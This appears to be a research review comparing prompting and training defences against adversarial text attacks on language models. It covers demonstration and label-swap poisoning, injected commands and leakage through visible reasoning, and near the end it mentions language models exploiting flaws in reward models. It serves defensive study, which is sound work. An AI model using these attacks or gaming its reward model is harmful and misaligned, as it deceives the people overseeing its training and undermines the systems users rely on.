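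## Do worked examples, explanations or longer reasoning in the prompt help?

A developer who can't retrain a model can still choose the demonstrations in its prompt. Unlike LM-BFF, this leaves the weights fixed. The developer can pick demonstrations that resemble the new input, add some altered as an attacker might alter them, or attach an explanation to each label. In published tests, adding altered demonstrations makes attacks on the input succeed less often, and explanations raise accuracy on difficult inference items by several points. Asking a capable model to think step by step gives much of the same benefit as explanations. Models trained to reason at length also seem harder to attack, but much of that evidence concerns jailbreaks.

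### How demonstrations work without training

Adversarial training relies on gradient descent to change the weights. *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (2023), a study of the code-writing model Codex, gives two reasons why the method doesn't carry over directly to in-context learning. A prompt has room for only a few demonstrations, and nothing updates the model afterwards. (Prompts can be far longer now than in 2023, so the lack of room matters less.)

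Demonstrations affect the prediction only as text that the model reads. With an instruction I, demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (x_k, y_k) and a new input x, the model predicts

the label y that maximises p(y | I, x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x).

A demonstration that resembles the input x can give the model evidence about the label that doesn't depend on the word the attacker changed. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, suggest that typos and synonyms exploit what the model learned in training, and that related examples in the prompt partly make up for this.

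An attacker can also target the demonstrations, since changing one can change the answer even if the input x stays the same. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes such an attack. It works better as the number of demonstrations grows, perhaps because there is more text to alter. Outsiders may be able to alter demonstrations if the developer draws them from customer reviews or support tickets.

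### One inference item, four prompts

*Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes an item with the first sentence "None of them supported her" and the second sentence "One of them supported her". The correct label is contradiction. If an attacker changed "supported" to "backed" in the second sentence, the label would still be contradiction, but the model might answer "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't mention backing. The table uses invented demonstrations to show how four prompts would handle the altered item.

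| Prompt | One of its demonstrations | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "A man is asleep." "A man is running." Contradiction | A label |
| Altered example | "Nobody helped him." "Somebody assisted him." Contradiction | A label |
| Explanation | The plain one, plus "A sleeping man can't be running." | A reason, then a label |
| Explanation for every label | The plain one, plus a case for each of the three labels | Three reasons, then a label |

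The plain demonstration doesn't involve synonyms. In the altered example, "assisted" replaces a second "helped", so the prompt gives the model a case where a synonym leaves the contradiction intact. This helps only if the developer has a similar example.

With an explanation prompt, the model might write that if none of them backed her, it can't be true that one did. Writing this out makes the model deal with "none" and "one", the words that decide the label. The last prompt follows *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025). The model has to argue for each label, then pick the one with the best argument. Entailment needs at least one supporter, neutral needs the first sentence to leave the matter open, and contradiction fits because "none" rules out "one".

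### Retrieved demonstrations under attack

Yu and colleagues compared random demonstrations with retrieved ones, which a search program selects for their similarity to the input. They mainly used LLaMA-2-7B, with eight-shot prompts and six datasets covering sentiment, inference and question type. Among the retrievers, BM25 matches words, while SBERT and Instructor compare embeddings.

Three of the attacks alter the input. Of the others, AdvICL alters the text of the demonstrations, Swap-Labels changes their labels, and the last attack replaces half of the example pool with irrelevant material. The table gives average attack success rates, with the retrieved column averaged over the three retrievers.

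| Attack | Target | Random demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Input | 53.6% | 49.8% |
| TextFooler | Input | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| BERT-Attack | Input | 67.7% | 62.1% |
| AdvICL | Demonstrations | 24.1% | 30.1% |
| Swap-Labels | Demonstrations | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Swap-Labels (Fix), a variant | Demonstrations | 59.8% | 54.7% |
| Irrelevant examples | Example pool | 4.0% | 5.5% |

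*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) summarises this study as showing that retrieval can help against attacks on the input but can hurt against attacks on the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues do say this, and their results support the part about the input. Every retriever lowers the average success rate of attacks on the input, by 4.0 to 4.9 points.

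The claim about demonstrations is much less well supported. Yu and colleagues report a 2% increase in attack success rate in their abstract, but averaging the three demonstration attacks gives a change of between −0.5 and +1.5 points, depending on the retriever. Retrieval clearly hurts under AdvICL and makes little difference when the attacker swaps labels freely. It helps on average against the variant, but it lowers the success rate on three of the six datasets and raises it on the other three.

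For a developer, these differences matter less than the success rate of about 90% for attacks that swap labels. If outsiders can change the labels in the pool, neither random nor retrieved demonstrations are safe.

A related method, kNN-ICL, does even worse under AdvICL, which succeeds against it 77.2% of the time. kNN-ICL stores the model's output for each training example and blends the answer to a new input with the labels of the nearest stored examples. Yu and colleagues suggest that small changes to a demonstration move it a long way in the space where the method looks for neighbours.

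The same study also tested newer and larger models on RTE, the two-label entailment task. Most attacks still worked on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Examples made against one model typically fooled others of similar size 15 to 40% of the time, though AdvICL's altered demonstrations did not transfer. Attack success rates were about 6 points lower on LLaMA-2-70B than on the 13B version.

### Adding altered examples to the pool

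Yu and colleagues propose a defence, DARD, that adds adversarial examples to the pool from which the retriever chooses prompt examples. They ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on training examples and kept the 16,206 altered texts that fooled the model, with their original labels. A prompt may contain only one version of any example. Without this rule, the retriever tended to fill the prompt with variants of a single text, which reduced both accuracy and robustness.

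The main test used RTE and attacked only the input. Yu and colleagues compare all three DARD systems with undefended BM25 retrieval, but their other results allow a comparison for each retriever. These are average success rates over the three attacks:

| Retriever | Without DARD | With DARD |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 58.5% |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% |

With SBERT, robust accuracy under TextFooler rises from 12.3% to 40.1%, and clean accuracy hardly changes. The gain in robust accuracy is about twice the paper's headline figure of 15 points.

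Yu and colleagues also report that DARD with SBERT beats adversarial training, which has an average attack success rate of 60.5%. But the adversarially trained model has a higher clean accuracy (77.2%, against 72.2% for DARD), which works out to a slightly higher robust accuracy (30.5% against 29.9%). The paper prints 77.22 for both the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy and its attack success rate under BERT-Attack, which may be a copying error. A tie would still be a good result for DARD, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

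The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 277 items, which would give each a margin of error of up to six points. More seriously, the same three attacks were used to create the pool and to test the defence. DARD may have taught the model about these attacks in particular, and an attack with a different style of substitution could succeed more often. Yu and colleagues also altered only the training examples that the retriever had picked for the test items. The operator of a real service can't know future inputs, so they would have to alter the whole pool. DARD avoids the memory needed to train a large model, but generating thousands of adversarial examples still takes a lot of computation.

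### Replacing the context of a tabular model

Djilani and colleagues apply a similar idea to models that read tables instead of sentences. TabPFNv2 and TabICL receive up to 10,000 labelled rows as context, such as past loan applications and their outcomes, and predict the label of a new row without any training on the task. The defence, adversarial in-context learning, changes the rows and leaves their labels and the model's weights as they are. It tries to find context changes δ* that solve

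minimise over δ* the average of max L(h(x + δ | X + δ*, Y), y), taken over allowed δ,

where h is the model, X and Y are the context rows and their labels, and δ is the attacker's change to the new row x. This has the same form as ordinary adversarial training, with the context in place of the weights.

The program divides the context into five parts. It attacks the rows in one part, using the other four as context, and puts the altered rows back with their original labels. It then does the same with the next part, so the context for later attacks already contains altered rows. The program repeats this for up to 20 rounds, starting from the clean version of each row every time so that the changes don't accumulate.

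The attacker in the tests could see the weights and the new context, so the attacks targeted the whole system, including its defense. The table gives accuracy on positive-class rows under CAA, an attack that combines gradients with a slower search. The fine-tuned models received adversarial training of their weights instead of a new context.

| Task | Model | Original | Fine-tuned weights | Altered context |
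|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| Credit | TabICL | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| Phishing links | TabPFNv2 | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| Phishing links | TabICL | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| Intensive care | TabICL | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Changing the context works far better than changing the weights, and overall accuracy on clean data falls by about two points at most. Conventional models with adversarial training can do even better. Their best results are 69.9% on credit, 91.8% on phishing and 66.6% on intensive care.

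The result depends on building the context with a strong attack. When Djilani and colleagues used only the gradient part of CAA, TabPFNv2 scored 94.7% on phishing links under that attack but 25.9% under full CAA, almost the same as its starting score. DARD was tested on the same attacks used to build its pool, so a similar failure could have gone unnoticed.

The general procedure carries over to text. A developer could attack each demonstration while the others serve as context, replace it with the altered version and repeat, whereas DARD makes its altered examples only once. The size of the gains probably doesn't carry over, because tabular models learn nearly everything about a task from thousands of rows in the context, while a language model given eight demonstrations already knows a lot about sentiment or entailment from training. With tabular data, a program can also adjust a number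 slightly and check that the row still obeys fixed rules, such as that a salary isn't negative, but no such rule guarantees that changing a word leaves a sentence's label intact.

### Explanations in the demonstrations

He et al. tested explanations on eight inference and paraphrase test sets that researchers call adversarial. Many of the examples aren't altered copies of ordinary inputs. HANS, for instance, contains sentence pairs whose shared words and structure misleadingly suggest entailment. The test sets are also fixed, so a higher score mainly suggests that a model relies less on such misleading cues.

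GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the explanations for the demonstrations after seeing one human-written explanation per label. The model being tested then wrote its own explanation along with its answer. This table gives average accuracy on the eight collections, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Plain demonstrations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.3% | 57.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8% | 66.3% |
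| Vicuna 30B | 61.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.4% | 70.4% |

The content of the explanations matters. When He and colleagues shuffled them so they no longer matched their demonstrations, GPT-3.5-turbo did much worse than with no explanations. Explanations written by people lowered the overall average for three of the five models. The item about support shows why. Given human-written explanations, Zephyr wrote "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her", which repeats the sentences without comparing them. Given explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo, Zephyr correctly stated that the second sentence contradicts the first.

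Retrieval did badly on these collections. With GPT-3.5-turbo, three retrieval methods scored 56.0 to 59.5% on the inference items, below the 61.4% of plain demonstrations. Yu and colleagues found a benefit from retrieval because their attacks changed words in items that otherwise resembled the pool of examples. HANS items are of a different kind from those in the pool, so the example with the most similar wording may have the wrong label for the test item. *Toward Robust In-Context Learning* (Xu, 2026) tries to fix this by using a stand-in for the unfamiliar data to choose varied demonstrations.

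### Are explanations better than "think step by step"?

Honda and Oka compared explanations with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, using GPT-4o on ANLI, the hardest inference items in their tests. These are averages over its three parts:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain demonstrations | 64.4% |
| Demonstrations with one explanation each | 68.2% |
| Plain demonstrations and "Let's think step by step" | 68.8% |
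| One explanation each, combining three sampled answers | 69.0% |
| Demonstrations with an explanation for every label | 70.9% |

A single explanation per demonstration gains 3.7 points over plain demonstrations but does no better than asking GPT-4o to think step by step. Explaining every label beats chain-of-thought prompting by only 2.1 points, but the lead appears in all three parts of ANLI. The demonstrations seem necessary, because when Honda and Oka told GPT-4o to consider why each label might be correct without demonstrations, it often wrote generic reasoning and scored 68.5%.

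The method reduces performance on ordinary data. The next table compares average results for plain demonstrations and for explanations for every label, on eight difficult test sets and two ordinary ones.

| Model | Difficult sets, plain / every label | Ordinary sets, plain / every label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3% / 77.2% | 87.3% / 84.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4% / 76.3% | 86.4% / 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7% / 75.3% | 84.1% / 82.8% |
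| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% / 74.8% | 83.3% / 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.9% / 62.0% | 66.9% / 70.1% |

With GPT-4o, the method raises overall accuracy only if more than about 36% of inputs are difficult, and with Phi-4 only if more than about 63% are. Few services receive that many difficult inputs, so a developer would want to use the longer prompt selectively. Honda and Oka suggest deciding from the input when to use it, but they don't test this.

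Some errors come from too much reasoning about the item. For example, GPT-4o sometimes used outside knowledge about a film director, although the task allows only what the first sentence supports.

### When more reasoning helps and when it doesn't

Longer text before the answer doesn't help in itself. He and colleagues tested five models with explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo. Its explanations were longer when it had no human examples to follow, and with these longer explanations four of the five models had lower average accuracy than with plain demonstrations. Asking for shorter explanations raised Mistral's average from 46.4% to 56.2% and Zephyr's from 58.1% to 62.3%. In maths tests by Mu and colleagues, chain-of-thought examples helped with misspelled questions but made no difference for questions with an irrelevant sentence added.

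All of this reasoning is prompted, but developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which may produce different results. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two such models from OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini. The models had no adversarial training on the tasks and no information about the attack. When they spent more computation on reasoning, many kinds of attack succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. There were important exceptions, and the researchers also devised new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

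Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when they controlled how long each model reasoned. But if the attacker could read the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each token of reasoning has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of revealing something the attacker wants. The chance that a chain of n tokens reveals it at least once is

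1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk entirely, since Wu and Xiang point out that attackers may extract it or exploit tools that the model uses while reasoning.

This danger matters less when a model labels film reviews, because only the final label counts. Visible reasoning could still help an attacker by showing which words the model relied on, whereas TextFooler has to find these by deleting words one at a time. The three papers on longer reasoning don't establish how well it protects against synonym swaps. Running TextFooler at several reasoning lengths would help answer this, but it would take a lot of compute because every query needs its own chain of reasoning.

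*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) presents the hypothesis that extra reasoning helps a model more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. Models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training, therefore gain the most. The paper reports benefits even in models trained without reinforcement learning, the usual way to train long reasoning. Less robust models also began to benefit when the researchers limited the attack to smaller changes.

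If the hypothesis holds for text classifiers, reasoning should help most with common misspellings and natural synonyms, which appear often in training data. It should help less with strange character strings, which a model may misread before it starts to reason.

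## Do the reported gains survive stricter tests and newer models?

Much of the evidence for prompting defences comes from tests against attacks published between 2018 and 2020, and most of the fine-tuned models have fewer than one billion parameters. Few of the studies had people check that the altered texts kept their labels, and hardly any let the attacker adapt to the defence. A weak attacker makes a model look more robust than it is, but altered texts whose correct label has changed usually have the opposite effect.

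### When the altered text no longer fits its label

Raman and colleagues showed machine-learning graduate students 250 questions with passages from BoolQ. TextFooler had altered about two thirds of these examples and successfully fooled the researchers' most robust model, RoBERTa trained with MVP and adversarial training. The rest were unaltered. The students answered each question from the passage alone, stated their confidence, and said whether they thought someone had tampered with the text.

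| | Unaltered | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 74% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 75% |
| Flagged as altered | 6% | 29% |

The students missed most of the alterations, but some of the altered texts were clearly harder to answer or had a different correct answer. The size of the effect is uncertain. If each text was judged once, the 11-point gap in accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points.

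A short calculation shows how this affects robust accuracy. Let A be clean accuracy, R the measured robust accuracy, and v the share of successful attacks that are invalid. The attack succeeds on A − R of all inputs, so discarding the invalid successes gives a robust accuracy of

R + v(A − R).

The model in the study had an accuracy of 81.7% on the original texts and 54.0% under attack. The students' accuracy was about 13% lower on altered texts, in relative terms, so perhaps about 13% of the successful attacks were invalid. Not counting these attacks as successes would raise robust accuracy to 57.6%. This is an upper limit, because TextFooler stops at its first success and might have found a valid substitution if the invalid one had been forbidden.

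Raman and colleagues conclude that MVP is more robust than its scores suggest. That is probably right, but the same correction would also raise the scores of the models it is compared with. If v were 0.13 for both, MVP's lead over head fine-tuning on BoolQ would shrink from 14.7 to 13.0 points. But v may differ between models, since an attack has to try stranger substitutions against a robust model, and a larger share of that model's failures may therefore be invalid. In that case, the measured scores would understate the benefit of a defence. The students saw examples made against only one model, so their answers can't show whether v differs.

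Invalid examples can also inflate robust accuracy. If changing "kid" to "girl" means one sentence no longer follows from the other, a model that keeps its old answer is wrong but is scored as right. A defence can therefore raise robust accuracy by making a model ignore differences that matter. Yang and colleagues' misleading-prompt training is worth checking for this, because it pulls the embeddings of a text and its misleading prompt together.

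Automatic attacks can produce far more invalid examples than the BoolQ study suggests. When Wang, Xu and colleagues built AdvGLUE, they found that up to 90% of the examples from some attacks were invalid. In the BoolQ study, Raman and colleagues let TextFooler change at most 10% of the words in a passage, which leaves less room for changing the meaning.

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, newer systems that receive an instruction and a set of options and return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score. They altered letters, words, sentences and sensor readings to attack a decision model called Jev, then gave the same 10,093 altered inputs to five other models. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each did the altered tasks without seeing the correct answer, and an attack counted as label-consistent only if both still got that answer.

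The table shows the share of initially correct decisions that at least one altered version turned wrong.

| Model | All alterations | Label-consistent alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |

The check cuts the attack success rate by roughly half to three quarters. It also changes the ranking, with Bosun looking the most robust before the check and second least robust after it. The models don't all support the same tasks, so small differences in rank mean little. Comparing defences by raw attack success could similarly lead researchers to choose the wrong one as best.

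The effect depends heavily on the task. For Jev in the multiple-choice format, the success rate fell from 93.9% to 73.5% on short film reviews, and from 98.0% to 20.4% on choosing which passage answers a query. The checked figures are probably somewhat too low, because the check rejects valid examples that also fool GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek. The true rates should lie between the unchecked and checked figures.

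One way to reduce the problem is to choose tasks where errors are hard to dispute. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests search systems by editing a passage unrelated to the query until the system ranks it first. A few swapped words will rarely make the passage relevant, so nobody has to decide whether it kept its exact meaning.

### Static, query-based and adaptive attacks

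A query-based attack falls between a static test set and an adaptive attack in strictness. It uses the scores of the model under test to search for new examples, but it isn't designed around the defence. The results for Jev suggest how much such a search adds to a static test. The search used Jev's scores, and the resulting label-consistent examples succeeded on 36.6% of Jev's decisions. The same examples were a static test for the other five models and succeeded on 12.5 to 22.5% of their decisions. Jev may also be a weaker model, so the search may not explain the whole gap.

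Most prompting defences have faced only static or query-based attacks.

| Defence | How the published tests attacked it | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on misleading prompts | New searches against the finished classifier, with TextFooler restricted in the preprint | Query-based |
| MVP | Four searches against each model, limited to 10% or 30% of words | Query-based |
| LM-BFF, PET and iPET | AdvGLUE | Static |
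| Second prefix tuned at test time | No reported attack that targets the second prefix | Probably static for the complete system |
| Perplexity filter | Phrases found without the filter in mind | Static |
| RoP (correct, then answer) | Alterations written by GPT-4o without a search | Static |
| PGO (searched instructions) | Alterations chosen to hurt the original instruction | Static |
| Masking, restoring and voting | Two searches through the complete system at default settings | Query-based |
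| DARD (altered demonstrations) | The same three attacks that produced the demonstrations | Query-based |
| Explanations in demonstrations | Fixed collections of difficult items | Static |

A query-based attack is a fair test of misleading-prompt training and MVP, because neither has a separate component to bypass. The main tests still missing for both methods are larger searches and attacks that use gradients. Query-based attacks are less informative about the second prefix and the random masks, because their effects may look like lasting robustness under an ordinary search.

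The altered context that Djilani and colleagues built for tabular models withstood an attacker who could see the whole system, but no prompting defence for text has passed a comparable test.

The size of the search also matters. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training* reports that weak attack budgets made models look more robust than they were. Its searches keep 16 partly altered texts at a time and try 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates in all. TextFooler needed 166 queries per short review against BERT. Raman and colleagues put no cap on queries, but TextFooler follows one path through the text and stops at the end, so it never runs a search that large.

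The same paper finds that training against one attack often gives little protection against others, which is a warning for DARD. The proposed remedy combines several kinds of training. For most kinds of alteration, it adds a penalty

w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where s(x) is the score of a text, s(x′) the score after the alteration, and w the weight of the penalty. The model pays only when an alteration raises the score, since that is what an attacker wants. Combining letter and word edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and shifted embeddings gave broader robustness than any one of them and also improved performance on the ordinary task.

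In research from 2025 and 2026 on jailbreaks and prompt injection, defences that only add wording to the prompt generally failed once attackers designed their attacks with the defence in mind, even where attacks had rarely succeeded in earlier tests. These attacks don't have to preserve an input's correct label, so the results don't prove that a correction instruction or a set of demonstrations would fail in the same way. But they do make it unwise to rely on tests of those methods that use only fixed attacks.

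### Defences that use no prompt

Raman and colleagues ran the only broad comparison that tested prompting and rival defences with the same models, tasks and attacks. MVP's average lead over the best rival in each test was 1.6 points with BERT-base and 2.7 with RoBERTa. Adding single-step adversarial training to MVP raised its lead with BERT-base to 5.8 points. On this evidence, a developer gains more from combining prompts with adversarial training than from choosing between them.

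The rivals in that comparison date from 2021 or earlier. PuRe, a newer defence by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind AdvGLUE), changes how a classifier condenses a text. BERT turns each token into a vector, and the vectors of one text tend to share a strong direction that common words dominate. PuRe finds this direction v, which has length one, and removes it from the matrix X, which has one row per token:

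X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ.

For example, three tokens at (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0) share the dominant direction (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). A self-attention step without trainable weights then combines these vectors, and the result goes to an ordinary classifier. Wang and colleagues suspect that attacks exploit the dominant direction, so a model without it is less vulnerable.

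PuRe removes what the words of a single text have in common. Yang and Liu's second prefix keeps activations close to the main directions in which whole texts differ from one another, so the two methods are not opposites, though they may look that way.

The table gives accuracy for BERT-base on the full SST-2 test set of 1,821 film reviews. The ALS method trains the model on less certain labels.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
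|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| FreeLB | 92.2% | 10.8% | 36.6% | 20.9% |
| ALS | 91.3% | 18.1% | 42.4% | 22.2% |
| PuRe | 90.9% | 30.4% | 47.2% | 36.0% |

These gains are large for a small loss of clean accuracy, but removing the shared direction doesn't explain most of them. Removal alone raises accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 10.3%. The self-attention step alone raises it to 16.1%, and the two together raise it to 30.4%.

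Randomness also contributes to PuRe's gains. PuRe uses a fast randomised method to estimate the direction it removes, so the model's scores can vary slightly between queries. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.5% on SST-2. On the paraphrase task MRPC, it fell from 17.2% to 3.9%, close to the 2.3% of standard training. Some of that drop comes from a less accurate model, since clean accuracy on MRPC also fell, from 82.2% to 75.8%. But noise can mislead a search that relies on small differences in score, and an attacker could average it out by repeating each query. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about PuRe could look for changes that avoid the removed direction, but they did not test such an attack.

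Wang and colleagues trained BERT on up to four altered versions of every text in SST-2. Robustness generally improved with each added version, but levelled off at three or four and never matched PuRe. More altered texts would therefore probably have strengthened Yang and colleagues' adversarial training baseline, up to a point.

The reported results for PuRe and MVP aren't comparable, even though both papers attack RoBERTa-base on SST-2 with TextFooler. Head fine-tuning without any defence keeps 40.2% accuracy in the MVP paper and 5.9% in the PuRe paper, mainly, it seems, because the MVP paper limited changes to 10% of the words and the PuRe paper used the default settings. This 34-point gap is more than twice the largest gain that either paper reports for a defence in this test. Comparing the two methods would require running both under the same limits.

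### A defence that refuses to answer

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines PuRe with two detectors for suspicious inputs in Llama-3-8B. One detector blocks the answer when the model's uncertainty about its first word is very high. The other appends a fixed question about whether the model is sure of its answer, so the system still partly relies on a prompt. A small network uses 31 measurements to select which of the three parts handles each input.

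The headline accuracies under attack range from 80 to 94%, but they cover only the inputs that the system answers, and it refuses most altered ones. The table also shows the share of all altered inputs that the system answers correctly, calculated from the paper's results, and the accuracy of PuRe alone, which never refuses.

| Dataset | Hybrid, accuracy when it answers | Hybrid, refused | Hybrid, correct out of all | PuRe alone |
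|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 89.4% | 81.1% | 16.9% | 76.3% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 79.9% | 90.0% | 8.0% | 76.3% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 87.2% | 86.5% | 11.8% | 70.5% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 94.1% | 96.8% | 3.0% | 75.5% |

Refusal can be the right response if a person then takes over. But it doesn't help a developer who needs a label for every review, and it lets an attacker who only wants to block certain texts succeed. The paper's attack success rates are also hard to interpret. In seven of the eight results for its two hybrid systems, the refusal rate and the attack success rate add up to within about one percentage point of 100%. The success rate therefore seems to count every answered input as a successful attack, although the paper's definition counts only wrong answers.

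On SIQA, the detector refuses 96.8% of altered questions and 0.3% of clean ones. However, its listed measurements include the change in meaning between the original and the altered input, which a real system couldn't calculate because it receives only one version of a text. If the network relied on that measurement, it would detect attacks less well in practice.

PuRe's own results on Llama-3-8B are easier to use, but they mix robustness with learning the task. On FEVER, PuRe scores 76.3% under attack and FreeLB 67.3%, while the undefended model scores 24.5%. PuRe also raises clean accuracy on FEVER from 51.8% to 81.7%, so part of the gain would appear without any attack. (The undefended model's results on HotpotQA are odd too, since it scores 51.0% under attack and 44.0% on clean questions.)

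### Cost and access

The next table compares what each kind of defence requires. The multiples are relative to standard fine-tuning with a classification head in each paper's own experiments, so they are only roughly comparable across papers.

| Defence | Training | Each prediction | Needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVP with four templates | 2× | 1.5× | Yes |
| FreeLB with five gradient steps | 2.6× | 1× | Yes |
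| PuRe | 1.2× | 1.1× | Yes |
| Hybrid defence | Several fine-tuned parts and a selector | About three model runs | Yes |
| RoP | None | Two calls | No |
| Masking, restoring and voting, ten copies | None | Twenty calls | No |
| Explanations in demonstrations | None | One longer call | No |

PuRe takes less compute than MVP to train and run, so compute isn't a reason to prefer prompts when a developer can fine-tune the model. MVP may still be the better choice when labelled data are scarce. For developers without access to the weights, the realistic alternatives to a prompt are a spellchecker or a separate model that screens the input.

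### What has changed with newer and larger models?

Newer pre-training has not made small fine-tuned classifiers much harder to fool. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned thirteen models on SST-2, from BERT to Qwen2.5, which appeared about six years later. These are the results for four of them without a defence:

| Model | Parameters | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% |
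| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 95.2% | 10.4% | 41.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 435 million | 96.5% | 9.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494 million | 93.5% | 5.7% | 34.7% |

The largest and newest model does slightly worse than BERT under TextFooler. PuRe raises its accuracy under TextFooler only to 9.1% and doesn't improve its accuracy under the other two attacks. Removing the three strongest directions instead of one raises the TextFooler accuracy to 13.2%. A defence that works well on BERT can therefore lose most of its effect on a model with a different design, and nobody has ruled this out for misleading-prompt training.

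Llama-3-8B has about sixteen times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-0.5B but is still easy to fool. When Abouzaid and colleagues attacked it on FEVER, its accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.0% under TextFooler, 20.4% under PWWS, 11.7% under letter changes and 2.4% under TextBugger. In contrast, TextFooler did more damage than TextBugger to Wang and colleagues' smaller models. One possible reason is that FEVER's claims depend on names and dates. Changing a letter in a name or a digit in a year can turn a true claim into a false one, and Abouzaid and colleagues don't report checking whether the labels were still correct after the attacks.

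Lan and colleagues ran the widest recent test. They kept 141 altered texts after further checks, with a person making the final decision on each, and ran them on 30 decision models, 24 of which had not been used to choose the examples. All 24 made mistakes. GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M had the lowest attack success rate, 11.4%, and its name indicates only 340 million parameters, so size is not the main protection. The rates are useful for comparing models, but they overestimate everyday risk because the selection favoured examples that fooled several models.

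Their larger set of examples also shows which tasks are still vulnerable. With label-consistent alterations in the multiple-choice format, attacks succeeded on 17 to 74% of short film reviews, depending on the model. When the task was to select the right software function for a request, attacks succeeded on at most 3.3% of examples for any model. Perhaps this is because a request usually contains several clues to the right function, while one or two words can decide the sentiment of a short review. Tests on the film reviews that researchers have used since 2019 may therefore overstate the danger for some practical tasks.

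Casual alterations to the input affect large general-purpose models less than they used to. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini lost little accuracy on the maths questions that Mu and colleagues altered, but the study didn't search for alterations that cause errors. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a full search with TextFooler or a similar attack against this year's largest commercial models, so their robustness to a determined attacker is largely unmeasured.

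Practical obstacles explain some of this. Many interfaces don't provide the confidence scores that TextFooler needs, and long reasoning makes every query expensive. The standard software, TextAttack, is also dated, and Wang and colleagues chose their three attacks partly because it offers little support for newer ones. But the cost isn't prohibitive for short texts if attacking a large model takes about as many queries as attacking BERT did.

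There is even less evidence on whether prompts help at this scale. The closest test of prompt-based fine-tuning, by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, found almost no advantage in the larger models, but it did not include MVP's averaging over templates.

Adversarial examples are now also a problem for models that judge other models' text. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The language model then behaves like an adaptive attacker, because training reinforces any flaw that inflates the score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training* reports that reward models with combined adversarial training were harder to exploit in this way and produced better-aligned language models.

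Other research has moved to prompt injection, and a model's robustness to altered text is a poor guide to its robustness against injection. Lan and colleagues added commands to the input or the instruction and measured the share of correct decisions that changed under at least one command. Injection changed 86.3% of OpenJEV's decisions, the most of the six models, although label-consistent alterations had changed only 12.8%, among the lowest shares. KEV's decisions changed more often under those alterations, at 20.0%, but least often under injection, at 22.5%.
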